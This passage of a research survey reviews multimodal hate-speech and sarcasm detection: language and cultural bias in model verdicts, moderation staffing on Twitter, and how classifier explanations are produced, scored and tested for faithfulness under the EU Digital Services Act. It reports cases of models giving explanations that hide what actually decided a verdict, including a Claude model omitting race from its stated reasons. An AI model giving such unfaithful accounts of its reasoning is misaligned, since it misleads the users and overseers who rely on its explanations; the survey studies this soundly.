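| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.4 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.3 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 48.1 | 30.2 | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 48.3 | 28.7 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
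| InstructBLIP | 31.4 | 38.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |

When prompts contained no examples, writing them in the local language instead of English lowered the average score for five of the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, and InstructBLIP improved from a very low score. When prompts included examples, local-language prompts did better than English ones for four models and worse for three, though the difference for GPT-4o mini was tiny.

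The examples themselves seem more useful, since adding them to a local-language prompt helped all seven models. We can't tell how much of the benefit depends on the particular memes, because Wang and colleagues used the same set throughout.

An average can also hide a change in the kind of mistake a model makes. With an English prompt and no examples, GPT-4o mini flagged 22% of harmless Arabic memes and missed 14% of hateful ones. With an Arabic prompt, it flagged 57% of the harmless memes and missed 7% of the hateful ones. Wang and colleagues think the Arabic prompt made it react to individual words. When examples were added to the Arabic prompt, it flagged only 10% of the harmless memes but missed 36% of the hateful ones. Since hateful posts are rare on real platforms, the prompt with examples would produce far fewer mistakes overall, but it might not suit a platform mainly concerned about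 missed hate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, flagged too little. With an Arabic prompt, it flagged only 2% of harmless Arabic memes but missed 54% of the hateful ones. The examples reduced its misses to 33% and raised its false alarms only to 4%. If both models have a Western bias, as the study concludes, that bias can't simply be a tendency to flag too much or too little.

The German results deserve little weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 rose from 63.5 to 70.8 when the prompt was in German, but both scores, and the error rates published with them, exactly fit a test set of 8 harmless memes and 11 hateful ones. If that was the test set, the whole improvement comes from a change in how the model classified one harmless meme. Wang and colleagues also describe all six datasets as native, but the German memes come from *Multi3Hate*, which translated them from English.

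Bui and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL in German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Matching the prompt's language to the annotators' country didn't significantly change the models' agreement with those annotators. A Hindi prompt raised Qwen2-VL's agreement with Indian labels by 5.1 points, but it also raised agreement with Chinese labels by 6.5 points, so it seems to have helped the model with the task in general rather than with Indian opinion in particular.

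### Whose judgment the models match

Bui and colleagues tested their five models in 50 settings, combining each model with each caption language, with and without the typed caption. All prompts were in English. In 42 of the 50 settings, the model agreed most with the American labels. It agreed least with the Indian labels in 30 settings and with the Chinese labels in 19. Bui and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong American bias.

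There are two simpler explanations. American annotators flagged the fewest memes, so a model that seldom flags anything will match them best. They also agreed with one another more than any other panel did, and a divided panel's majority labels are harder for any model to predict. The next table compares these explanations with the results for two models that were given only the picture.

| | US | Germany | Mexico | China | India |
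|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memes that annotators called hateful | 51% | 59% | 55% | 63% | 60% |
| Agreement among annotators (alpha) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of a program that flags nothing | 49% | 41% | 45% | 37% | 40% |
| InternVL2, Hindi captions | 48.4% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o, English captions | 75.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% | 68.7% | 63.1% |

InternVL2's results fit the first explanation closely. Its scores are within four points of what it would get by flagging nothing, and the countries rank in the same order except that Germany and India are swapped. It looks like the model can't read Hindi and flags almost nothing, so counting its results as evidence of American values would be a mistake, even though it is one of the 42 settings.

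Flagging too little does not by itself explain why GPT-4o matched the American annotators. If it did, GPT-4o would have agreed least with the Chinese annotators, who flagged the most, but it agreed with them 5.6 points more often than with the Indian annotators. Differences in agreement among annotators don't explain this either. The Indian annotators agreed with one another slightly more than the Mexican annotators did, yet GPT-4o matched the Mexican labels 6 points more often than the Indian ones.

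So GPT-4o fails to predict something about the Indian labels. The evidence for a specifically American bias is weaker. GPT-4o is only 3.6 points more accurate on American labels than on German ones, and this could be partly because Americans flagged less and agreed with each other more. A second panel from each country would also help, because if two Indian panels matched each other only 65% of the time, GPT-4o's 63% would be about as good as anyone could expect.

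Even when GPT-4o was given the Hindi versions, it matched the American labels more often (69.7%) than the Indian ones (65.4%), although the Indian annotators had judged those same Hindi captions and the Americans had judged the English originals.

We still can't tell from this whether GPT-4o lacked knowledge or had different norms. The memes came from a mainly English-language website, so American annotators and a model trained on a lot of English text may both have recognised references that Indian annotators didn't. GPT-4o could then agree with the Americans because it understood the jokes as they did, even if it didn't share their views on what is acceptable. Asking GPT-4o to explain each meme before judging it would help to separate the two explanations.

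Bui and colleagues also tried naming the annotators' country in the prompt. In English, this lowered GPT-4o's agreement with Indian labels from 63.2% to 60.1%, and its agreement with labels from each of the other countries also fell. Qwen2-VL's scores hardly changed. Naming the country should have helped if the models had learned what people in India find hateful but used American standards by default. Lee and colleagues got small gains from country tags on text, but their models had been trained on labels from each country. A country's name alone may just lead a model to apply a stereotype.

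### Understanding a joke and letting it pass

The misses that Kmainasi and colleagues examined are the clearest sign of a disagreement over norms, because Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the words correctly but still treated the attack as an acceptable joke. But they don't show that it was applying another culture's norms. To show that, we would need evidence that people elsewhere, such as in the United States, also considered those memes harmless. Gemini 2.5 Pro might simply have a higher threshold for calling a joke harmful than most people anywhere.

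Some results from *Harm or Humor* suggest this. The newer Gemini 3 Pro missed more harmful jokes than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every medium. The table shows how much harm each model caught in images.

| Recall of harmful images | English, implicit | English, explicit | Arabic, implicit | Arabic, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 81.2% | 41.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 61.3% | 23.3% | 43.7% |

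Sharshar and colleagues read the outputs and found that Gemini 3 Pro often described harmful jokes as benign humour. It did this in English too, and it caught less implicit harm in English images than in Arabic ones. Its accuracy on text was about the same in English (79.7%) and Arabic (80.2%). If the model were applying American norms to Arabic jokes, it should have had more trouble with the Arabic ones.

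They also suggest that refusals lowered Gemini 3 Pro's scores, because they counted an empty response as "harmful". But refusals can't have lowered its image scores much. A refusal on a safe image would have counted as a false positive, and Gemini 3 Pro's false-positive rate works out at about 2% in English and 0.3% in Arabic. A refusal on a harmful image would have counted as correct and raised its recall.

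The definition of "harmful" probably also contributed. A model that treats a joke as harmful only if it demeans someone will classify as harmless many jokes that the annotators marked as harmful for their theme alone, as GPT-5.2 did with the pun about a penis. Gemini 3 Pro's permissive readings may be wrong by the annotators' standard but reasonable by a narrower one.

Training a model on more Arabic text doesn't guarantee that it will judge Arabic jokes well. Sharshar and colleagues tested three models designed for Arabic. On Arabic text, one of them, AceGPT, flagged about 22% of the harmful jokes and 19% of the safe ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Another, ALLaM, flagged about 94% of the harmful jokes but also 76% of the safe ones. GPT-5.2, which isn't specialised for Arabic, did much better than either, though it is presumably also much larger.

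Labelled examples from the same place as the content seem more useful. On memes collected by Kmainasi and colleagues, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B detected 32% of the hateful ones without examples. It detected 45% with five similar memes and their labels in the prompt, and 66% after fine-tuning on 3,500 labelled memes. Labelled memes can teach a model what local annotators consider hateful and supply some of the references it lacked, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model had been missing the local standard or the references.

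### Detection and staffing on a real platform

Benchmarks contain far more hate than ordinary traffic does, so they can mislead about how languages compare. For *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), native speakers labelled random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The samples included 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. The study covered hate speech in general, used only text, and didn't label irony.

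The researchers measured average precision. To calculate it, we rank the tweets from most to least suspicious and read down the list. At each hateful tweet, we note the share of tweets so far that are hateful, then average those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of all tweets that are hateful.

The best available model for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Scores on standard research datasets were much higher. The best open-source model for Indonesian scored 90.2% on those datasets but 3.5% on real tweets, possibly because it had trained on posts similar to those in the research data.

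English wasn't the easiest language, with a best score of 10.1%, about the same as for Arabic. The best score was 42.9% for tweets from India and 12.3% for tweets from the United States, although both samples are mostly English. The share of hateful tweets probably explains part of this difference, since average precision tends to rise with that share, and 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful.

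*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study of the same day. It used 540,000 tweets and the definition of hate speech in Twitter's own rules. HateDay also counted attacks on political groups, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. The table shows the new results for each language, including the share of hateful tweets that were gone five months later.

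| Language | Share of tweets that were hateful | Average precision of best model | Hateful tweets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% | 19.9% |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% | 17.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% | 9.4% |
| German | 0.25% | 12% | 16.2% |
| English | 0.19% | 11% | 25.9% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% | 22.4% |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% | 24.3% |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% | 23.2% |

Detection was far worse in Turkish than in Portuguese, even though hateful tweets were more than four times as common in Turkish, so prevalence doesn't explain the order of the languages. The best available model in every language was Perspective API, a widely used Google tool that doesn't officially support Turkish. Perspective scored 2% on the Turkish tweets, a small improvement on the roughly 0.5% that a random ranking would score.

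Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, with no examples in the prompt. It caught much of the hate but flagged so many harmless tweets that it couldn't have moderated any of the eight languages on its own. They propose using a classifier's scores to choose which tweets human reviewers see first, because half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. How well this would work depends on how many reviewers each language has.

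To estimate this, they simulated a queue in which reviewers started with tweets that looked hateful and were already getting attention. They took staff numbers from a transparency report the company filed in the European Union in 2023. They assumed that 31% of each language's reviewers worked on hate speech, that each reviewed 100 tweets an hour, and that three people checked every tweet. Under these assumptions, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of people's engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages with published staffing.

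That average hides large differences between languages. English, French and German had enough reviewers to make a real difference, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have had almost no effective moderation. About 1,000 reviewers could have prevented most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, because detection was weaker and there were many more tweets to check.

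The main problem in Spanish was that there were too few reviewers to read what the model found, even though it ranked Spanish tweets better than English or German ones. Better training data would do little about this shortage. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hate in all eight languages would have cost about 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue.

Twitter's removal rates did not clearly follow the differences in staffing between languages. Only about 20% of hateful tweets were gone after five months, and the differences between languages weren't statistically significant. German had the best staffing relative to its needs but one of the lowest removal rates. However, the samples contained only 32 hateful tweets in Portuguese and 58 in English, so fairly large differences could have gone undetected. The removals also include tweets that users deleted themselves,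 and hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than comparable harmless ones. Twitter may have done too little about hate speech in any language for staffing to make a difference.

The simulation doesn't measure how much hateful sarcasm the extra reviewers would find. They would see a sarcastic attack only if the classifier ranked it near the top, and non-hateful insults made up 38% of the top 0.5%. In the *SarcasTraps* experiment, fine-tuned Turkish classifiers missed most of the hateful sarcasm even though they caught most of the plain hate.

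## How classifiers write explanations and how these are scored

A reviewer who sees only a classifier's score doesn't know why the classifier flagged a post. The reason matters a lot with sarcasm, because the reviewer may have missed an insult or the classifier may have missed a joke. Many newer classifiers therefore write a few sentences explaining each verdict.

*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a faulty explanation. A meme shows a woman, and its caption admires her as a "sandwich maker" that doubles as an ironing board. A model that the researchers had trained to explain its verdicts took the mock product description literally and judged the meme harmless, explaining that the joke was about "a practical use of a kitchen appliance". The explanation is fluent, and anyone who read it without seeing the picture would probably accept it.

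That explanation is wrong about the meme, but it may still be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the verdict. If the model did mistake the woman for an appliance, a reviewer could see from the explanation what had gone wrong. A plausible explanation sounds reasonable, and a persuasive one moves the reader towards its verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. Neither has to be faithful. A classifier could flag every meme that mentions Methodists and each time produce a thoughtful paragraph about religious stereotypes, which might even be true but wouldn't be the reason for the verdict.

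An explanation can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, because each piece of text a language model produces depends on the earlier ones. Even then, the explanation may make no difference, because processing the picture may already have determined that the verdict would be "hateful".

### Reasons written by people

Researchers wanted human-written explanations to train or score models that write their own. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) introduced HatReD, a dataset of 3,304 reasons why 3,228 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes collection are hateful. The memes cover hate in general.

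Four native English speakers wrote the reasons, which average 14 words. Before writing, they saw what kind of characteristic the meme attacked (such as religion) and the type of attack (such as contempt). They followed one of two templates, usually the one consisting of a verb, a target and what the meme implies about the target.

Somebody else had already decided which memes were hateful, and the annotators only had to explain why. They didn't have to explain why a harmless meme was harmless. The template also leaves out how the joke works. For a meme that praises Methodists' honesty over a photo of a pickpocket, it would produce something like "vilifies the Methodists by suggesting that they steal", with no mention of the false praise.

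Hee and colleagues fine-tuned six models to write such reasons, and people rated the results out of 5. T5, which wrote the most relevant reasons of the six, scored 4.6 for fluency but only 3.1 for relevance, while human-written reasons scored 4.9 and 4.4. On 50 memes from a different collection, T5's fluency was still 4.5 but its relevance fell to 1.9. A model's explanation can therefore be almost as fluent as a person's even when it misinterprets the meme.

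T5 received a written description of each picture instead of the picture itself. One meme presented an elderly white man as the face of terrorism, but the description mentioned only "a senior man", and T5 wrote that the meme vilified Muslims. When the researchers added the word "white", T5 named white people as the target. Without that detail, it had apparently relied on a stereotype.

The researchers intended such models to explain memes that a classifier had already flagged. They advised caution about using HatReD to train the classifier.

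### An interpretation before the verdict

*Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) presents IntMeme, a system that explains a meme before classifying it. An existing vision-language model writes a three-sentence interpretation of the meme without seeing the correct label. Separate components turn the interpretation and the meme into numbers, and a final layer combines the two into a verdict.

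The interpretation can affect the verdict, but the classifier also receives the meme and can classify it without the interpretation. On the Hateful Memes dataset, one version of IntMeme was 68.2% accurate when it used only the interpretation, 70.3% when it used only the meme, and 71.5% when it used both. The interpretation may therefore have made no difference for many memes.

One meme shows a crowd with rainbow flags and the question of when you last saw so many mentally ill people on a street. According to the interpretation, the meme was about the prevalence of mental illness in the community. The interpretation missed the insult to LGBTQ+ people, but IntMeme still correctly flagged the meme. Hee and Lee used LIME, a tool that removes words and records how the classifier's score changes, and found that "mentally", "mental" and "ill" in the interpretation had contributed heavily to the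 verdict. IntMeme seems to have been right partly because of a misreading. A reviewer who relied on the interpretation would have removed the right meme while believing that it attacked somebody else. *Beyond Accuracy* has a separate category for correct classifications with flawed reasoning.

Hee and Lee ran the LIME check on only two memes, chosen from those that IntMeme classified correctly and a classifier without interpretations got wrong. The interpretation is most likely to have mattered for these memes, so the check can't show how often it matters in general. Hee and Lee also report that the interpretations often took sarcasm and wordplay too literally.

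### Explaining first in ExPO-HM

In explain-then-detect systems, a single model writes its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Mei and colleagues found that earlier systems of this kind mostly did worse than classifiers fine-tuned to give only a verdict. The table shows macro-F1 on Hateful Memes, MAMI (misogynistic and harmless memes) and PrideMM (memes on LGBTQ+ themes). None of these tests separates ironic hate from other hate.

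| System | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning, verdict only | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| RA-HMD, verdict only | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| LOREHM, explains first | 65.6 | 75.3 | not tested |
| U-CoT+, explains first | 72.4 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, explains first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, explains first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

U-CoT+ is a partial exception, since it beat simple fine-tuning on MAMI. U-CoT+ and LOREHM worked mainly through prompts, so it isn't surprising that models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled memes usually did better. The row for standard reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison because it uses the same model as simple fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Explaining first lowered that model's scores by between 0.5 and 2.4 points, and lowered a smaller version's score on Hateful Memes by 8.5 points.

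Mei and colleagues suggest two causes: the models' reasoning often left out the right target or type of attack, and rewarding a correct yes or no gave little guidance on how to reason. ExPO-HM is meant to fix both by imitating how companies train human moderators.

Before training, a person condenses each dataset's guidelines into a short policy manual. One entry defines mocking as belittling a group or making jokes about it. The model receives the manual with each meme and learns to name the type of attack or the group attacked. Mei and colleagues also tried starting with HatReD's human-written reasons, but the final score on Hateful Memes was then 79.2 instead of 81.1.

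In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each meme, each with an explanation followed by an answer. The training procedure scores every response and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The questions are only about attack types and targets until halfway through this stage, after which half the questions ask only whether the meme is hateful.

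Each response earns a reward with three parts:

reward = format + accuracy + certainty

The format part is 1 if the response has an explanation and then an answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy part is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with partial credit on the detailed questions. The certainty part depends on what the researchers call conditional decision entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about its answer once it has written the explanation:

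*H* = −Σ *p*(*d*) log *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *d* after processing the meme and its own explanation. With base-2 logarithms, *H* is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is evenly split between yes and no. The certainty part then works as follows:

| | *H* of 0.1 or less (at least 98.7% sure) | *H* of 0.3 | *H* of 0.5 or more (at most 89% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
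| Correct answer | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The model therefore does best if it is sure when right and unsure when wrong. The idea is that good reasoning should lead to a clear and correct decision. On Hateful Memes, the manual raised macro-F1 from 74.5 to 75.8, the order of the questions raised it to 78.4, and the certainty reward raised it to 81.1.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. A response that describes a gun that isn't in the picture earns the full reward if the verdict is right and the model is confident in it. A low *H* also doesn't show that the explanation made the model confident, because the model still has the meme as input when it decides and could have been just as confident without the explanation. Measuring *H* with the explanation removed, or replaced with one from a different meme, would help to test this.

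The certainty reward only partly did what it was meant to do. ExPO-HM was more certain when its verdicts were right (average *H* of 0.019) than when they were wrong (0.048), but on average it was very confident in its mistakes too, which the reward was supposed to discourage. With standard reinforcement learning, the average *H* for wrong verdicts was 0.226.

ExPO-HM did flag the sandwich-maker meme, and explained that it degrades women. It also correctly flagged a picture of dogs with the caption "a group of men". But its explanation treated the caption as a derogatory term and cited speciesism, a prejudice against animals, even though the meme insults men, not the dogs.

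### Learning the background first in ProKDA

Xu and colleagues, who had AI agents look up the references in hateful memes, went further and separated the explanation from the verdict. Their system is called ProKDA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three different ways and tested it on Hateful Memes:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Background notes and verdict together, in one answer | 72.0% |
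| Verdict only | 75.6% |
| Background notes first, then verdict in a separate stage | 81.9% |

They think the two tasks interfere with each other when a model learns them together. One likely reason is that the notes have many words while the verdict has one. This kind of training teaches the model to predict every word of the target answer, so much of the training would go into phrasing the notes. In separate stages, the model can first learn what memes refer to and then concentrate on the decision. But it also gets more training in total, so interference may not explain the whole difference.

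Separating the explanation from the verdict makes it harder to know whether the explanation is faithful. GPT-4o had the correct label when it wrote the background notes, so the notes justify a known answer, as HatReD's reasons do. The finished model answers the detection prompt with only yes or no. To get explanations for their case studies, Xu and colleagues used a different prompt that asked whether the meme was hateful and, if so, how the image and text convey the hate. The published accuracy therefore covers only verdicts given without explanations, and the model may have relied on different features when it answered the explanation prompt.

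### What the scores measure

Both teams scored explanations by comparing them with the human-written reasons in HatReD. Mei and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate each match from 0 to 10. ExPO-HM averaged 6.2, compared with 5.2 for standard reinforcement learning. ExPO-HM scored 5.0 with GPT-5 as the judge and 7.0 with Google's Gemma 3, but it ranked first with all five judge models.

The judge's prompt contained the human reason and the model's explanation and verdict, but not the meme, so the judge couldn't check whether the explanation described the picture correctly. An alternative version of the prompt capped an explanation's score at 2 if the verdict was wrong. Scores from that version depend partly on accuracy, which the researchers had already measured separately.

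People who could see the memes rated ExPO-HM's explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, where 2 means a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits. They also found that the verdict followed from the explanation in every case, but an explanation can pass this test even if it misreads the meme, as in "this is about a kitchen appliance, so it's harmless".

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and three computer science students rate explanations from 1 to 5. These are the students' averages:

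| | Before training | ProKDA |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 2.35 | 3.94 |
| Readability | 4.47 | 4.79 |
| Soundness | 2.14 | 3.67 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.39 | 4.06 |

The scoring prompt counts persuasiveness as a merit and defines it as whether the explanation "convincingly explains why the meme is hateful". The students rated ProKDA's explanations higher for persuasiveness than for soundness. The gap is small, but it was even smaller before training. Developers who chose between models by such scores could favour one that argues better without understanding memes better.

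HatReD includes reasons only for hateful memes, so these scores don't measure what a model writes about harmless ones. A model could make a convincing accusation against every meme without lowering its score. This is a serious gap for irony, since models wrongly flag a lot of harmless sarcasm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* that models explaining their verdicts on memes were more likely to invent harm than to overlook it.

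A high score can't show that an explanation is faithful to how the classifier made its decision, because the score depends only on the explanation's text. Suppose a program flags every meme that contains the word "Methodist", and a good writer then supplies the reasons. On memes that do attack Methodists, these explanations would score very well for informativeness, soundness and persuasiveness. To assess faithfulness, a judge would need to know something about how the program works, or at least see how it behaves on other memes.

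Many users may not want faithful explanations. *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 15 AI researchers about explanations of text-only abusive content. Of these, 73% wanted explanations that fit human reasoning, and 20% wanted ones that fit the model's reasoning. The first kind could help someone understand an unfamiliar slur, but someone appealing against a removal, or an engineer trying to fix the classifier, needs the second.

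### One reference for many readers

Comparing an explanation with a human reason assumes that the human reason is right. In the survey by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, the researchers judged 39% of the reference explanations not good. Those references came from fixed templates, which may be part of the reason. Automatic comparisons with them were also unreliable. One model's explanations were more than 70% similar to the references according to BERTScore, which compares meanings, but less than 3% similar according to BLEU, which counts matching strings of words.

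Even a good reference usually records only one interpretation. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) describes a dataset from X, Weibo and 4chan that contains 1,557 reasons why posts are hateful, and most of the hateful posts have only one reason. HatReD gives more than one reason for some memes, mainly because those memes attack more than one group, not because annotators interpreted them differently.

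This hides the kind of disagreement that *Multi3Hate* found between countries. A German annotator might write that the meme about New Year in Cologne blames refugees for the assaults of 2015. If that were the reference, an explanation about a party would get a low score. But if the reference came from somebody who thought the meme was about a party, the German interpretation would get the low score, and a judge might even think the model had made up the assaults.

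Using a single reference explanation is a problem even if everyone understands the meme. For the *Multi3Hate* meme that insulted a father, an explanation based on Indian norms might match an Indian annotator's reason and contradict an American's. Researchers could collect a reason from each group and report a separate score for each. The scores would show which group's interpretation the model tends to give, though they wouldn't settle who is right.

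### Checking the facts in an explanation

Wang, Zhao and colleagues used a method that depends less on a reference. A language model splits each explanation into small factual claims about the image, and a verifier checks each claim against the image. The score is the share of claims that the image supports.

Several ways of producing explanations were tested on four sets of harmful and harmless memes. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B simply reasoned before answering, between 19% and 27% of its claims were not supported by the pictures. A version with more than four times as many parameters did no better (19% to 31%).

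More accurate classifiers didn't reliably give better explanations. With the larger model, DeepEyes, which lets the model inspect parts of the picture, raised accuracy on MAMI from 69.3% to 82.8%. But the share of supported claims fell from 80.6% to 74.1%, and a score for whether the explanation names the right kind of harm fell from 89.4 to 79.1.

This test is useful, but it measures whether an explanation is true, not whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reason for flagging the meme. A perfect description of the picture is unfaithful if the model flagged the meme because of one word in the caption. An explanation can also be faithful but false, as when a model wrongly detects a gun in the picture, flags the meme because of it, and cites the gun as the reason.

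### Changing what the explanation cites

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the feature it cites and running the model again. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. Under this definition, an explanation can fail by citing something that made no difference or by leaving out something that did.

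Suppose a classifier flags the pickpocket meme and explains that the caption praises Methodists' honesty while the photo implies that they steal. If that is the real reason, we can predict what should happen when the meme changes:

| Change to the meme | Expected verdict if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| A baker at work replaces the pickpocket | Changes to harmless |
| "Estate agents" replaces "Methodists" | Changes to harmless, since a job isn't a protected characteristic |
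| The pickpocket's coat is blue instead of brown | Stays hateful |

If the classifier still flags the version with the baker, the photo probably wasn't decisive, and the model may have been reacting to the word "Methodists". One such result isn't conclusive, because a meme can be hateful for two reasons and stay hateful when one is removed, so researchers need to test many memes.

Matton used a second language model to make realistic changes of this kind to written questions, and found explanations that hid the influence of social bias on the answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict how they will answer altered questions. In one case, however, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave their occupation as the main reason. When the researchers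 changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the prediction reversed. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Explanations can evidently be informative on average and still leave out what decided a particular case.

Another approach is to ask the model what change would reverse its verdict, then make that change and check whether the verdict reverses. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends running the altered text in a new conversation so that the first verdict can't influence the second. The study found that models' answers to this question are unreliable. Neither this study nor the two before it was about irony or memes.

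### Tests on hate speech classifiers

In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind on hate speech in general, using six text-only datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. They had seven models explain their verdicts, then masked the words each explanation quoted from the post and measured how much the estimated probability of hate changed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 on a post the model called hateful, the quotation scores 0.6. On posts with explicit hate, GPT-4o did best. Mistral 7B and the smallest of three Gemma models often quoted irrelevant words, though their accuracy was competitive.

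The test works less well for harmless sarcasm. When the model classifies a post as harmless, the quotation's score is one minus the change in the probability of hate, so it scores highest if masking it makes no difference. Suppose a classifier classifies the tenant's joke about spoons as harmless because the post includes the landlord's message, and the explanation quotes that message. Masking the message might raise the probability of hate from 0.1 to 0.8, which would show that the message was the real reason, but the quotation would score only 0.3. Hu and Lee's separate consistency check penalises explanations of harmless posts that name a protected group, so it would also penalise this one for mentioning Methodists.

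Masking can also produce gibberish, and a model's reaction to gibberish isn't good evidence of how it handled the original post. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead replaces words with fluent, neutral alternatives. On HateXplain, a collection of hateful and harmless posts, it scored 0.627 for identifying the words that mattered. Ordinary LIME, the tool Hee and Lee used, scored 0.336, and guessing would score about 0.5.

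Fluent replacements seem especially important for irony, which depends on the whole sentence. Masking "honest" in the pickpocket caption would leave the joke incomplete, whereas changing it to "dishonest" would turn the sarcasm into an open insult. A classifier that correctly interprets the sarcasm should flag both the original caption and the open insult.

Other researchers have checked whether a model's reasons are consistent. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), a Llama model classified a post from HateXplain as toxic and listed its reasons. When asked whether it needed more reasons from the text, it indicated that it didn't. It then gave new reasons when asked about information from outside the text. Such inconsistency is a reason to doubt a model's explanations, but consistency wouldn't show that they are faithful, since a model can repeat the same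 false reason every time.

Sometimes a model returns no reasoning to test. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) describes giving GPT-5 the sarcastic comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts" and asking only whether the comment was toxic. The response contained no reasoning text, even though reasoning was switched on.

There is much less evidence for memes. Mei and colleagues and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether changing the feature that an explanation cites would change the verdict. They could test this without making new memes by using the benign confounders in Hateful Memes. If a model's explanation cites the skunk in a photo as the reason a compliment about someone's smell is insulting, the model's verdict should change when the photo shows roses instead.

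## Whether explanations improve decisions or only persuade

Suppose a platform removes the tenant's joke about spoons and sends her a well-written explanation of how the post portrays Methodists as thieves. She finds it so reasonable that she doesn't appeal. The explanation has ended the dispute, but nobody at the platform knows that the joke they removed was about a landlord.

Moderation is accountable to the people it affects if it passes three tests:

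- People learn the real ground for a decision.
- They can contest it before somebody who has the power to change it.
- The platform corrects the decision if it was wrong.

Persuasion alone meets none of these. A convincing explanation may be unfaithful, so that the tenant doesn't learn why the classifier flagged her post. It may also discourage her from appealing. If she does appeal, the employee who reviews the case may find the same explanation just as convincing.

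An explanation can be useful to her without persuading her. If the platform writes that the only target it found in the post was Methodists, she may think this is silly, but she now knows to send the landlord's message. Facebook gave its user no such help in the "two buttons" case, because it upheld the removal under a different rule from the one it had named.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act, as *All DSA Articles* summarises it, requires companies that host users' posts to explain their moderation decisions to the people affected. The company must state which law or rule it applied, what facts it relied on and why the post breaks that law or rule. It must also disclose whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision, and tell the user how to appeal.

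Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". They must reverse any decision that a complaint shows to be unfounded. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to a model.

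Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to any certified outside body. According to Prighter, this right covers people who reported a post as well as those who wrote one. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, so it is a weaker guarantee of correction than a court ruling. Very small platforms are exempt from most of these appeal duties.

The Act's strongest protection is the right to contest a decision. It is harder to enforce that people learn the real reason for it. A notice can contain every required part and still give the wrong reason, and a regulator who reads only the notice can't tell. To check, someone would have to run the classifier on altered versions of the post and see whether its output changes as the stated reason implies.

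The Act also makes platforms publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These figures can mislead because they don't show how many mistakes remain. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 50 people appeal, 40 of them rightly, and the platform reverses 30 decisions, it can report a reversal rate of 60%, but 70 mistakes remain. Now suppose it sends more persuasive explanations, and only 20 people appeal, 16 of them rightly. The drop in complaints would look like progress, and with 12 reversals the rate would still be 60%, but 88 mistakes would remain.

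Platforms could get a better estimate by having people check a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. They aren't required to count satire separately, so their published totals don't show how often appeals restore satirical posts. The experiments described below measured how explanations affect people's judgments of posts, headlines or conversations, but not whether explanations change who appeals.

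### Arguments for a verdict chosen in advance

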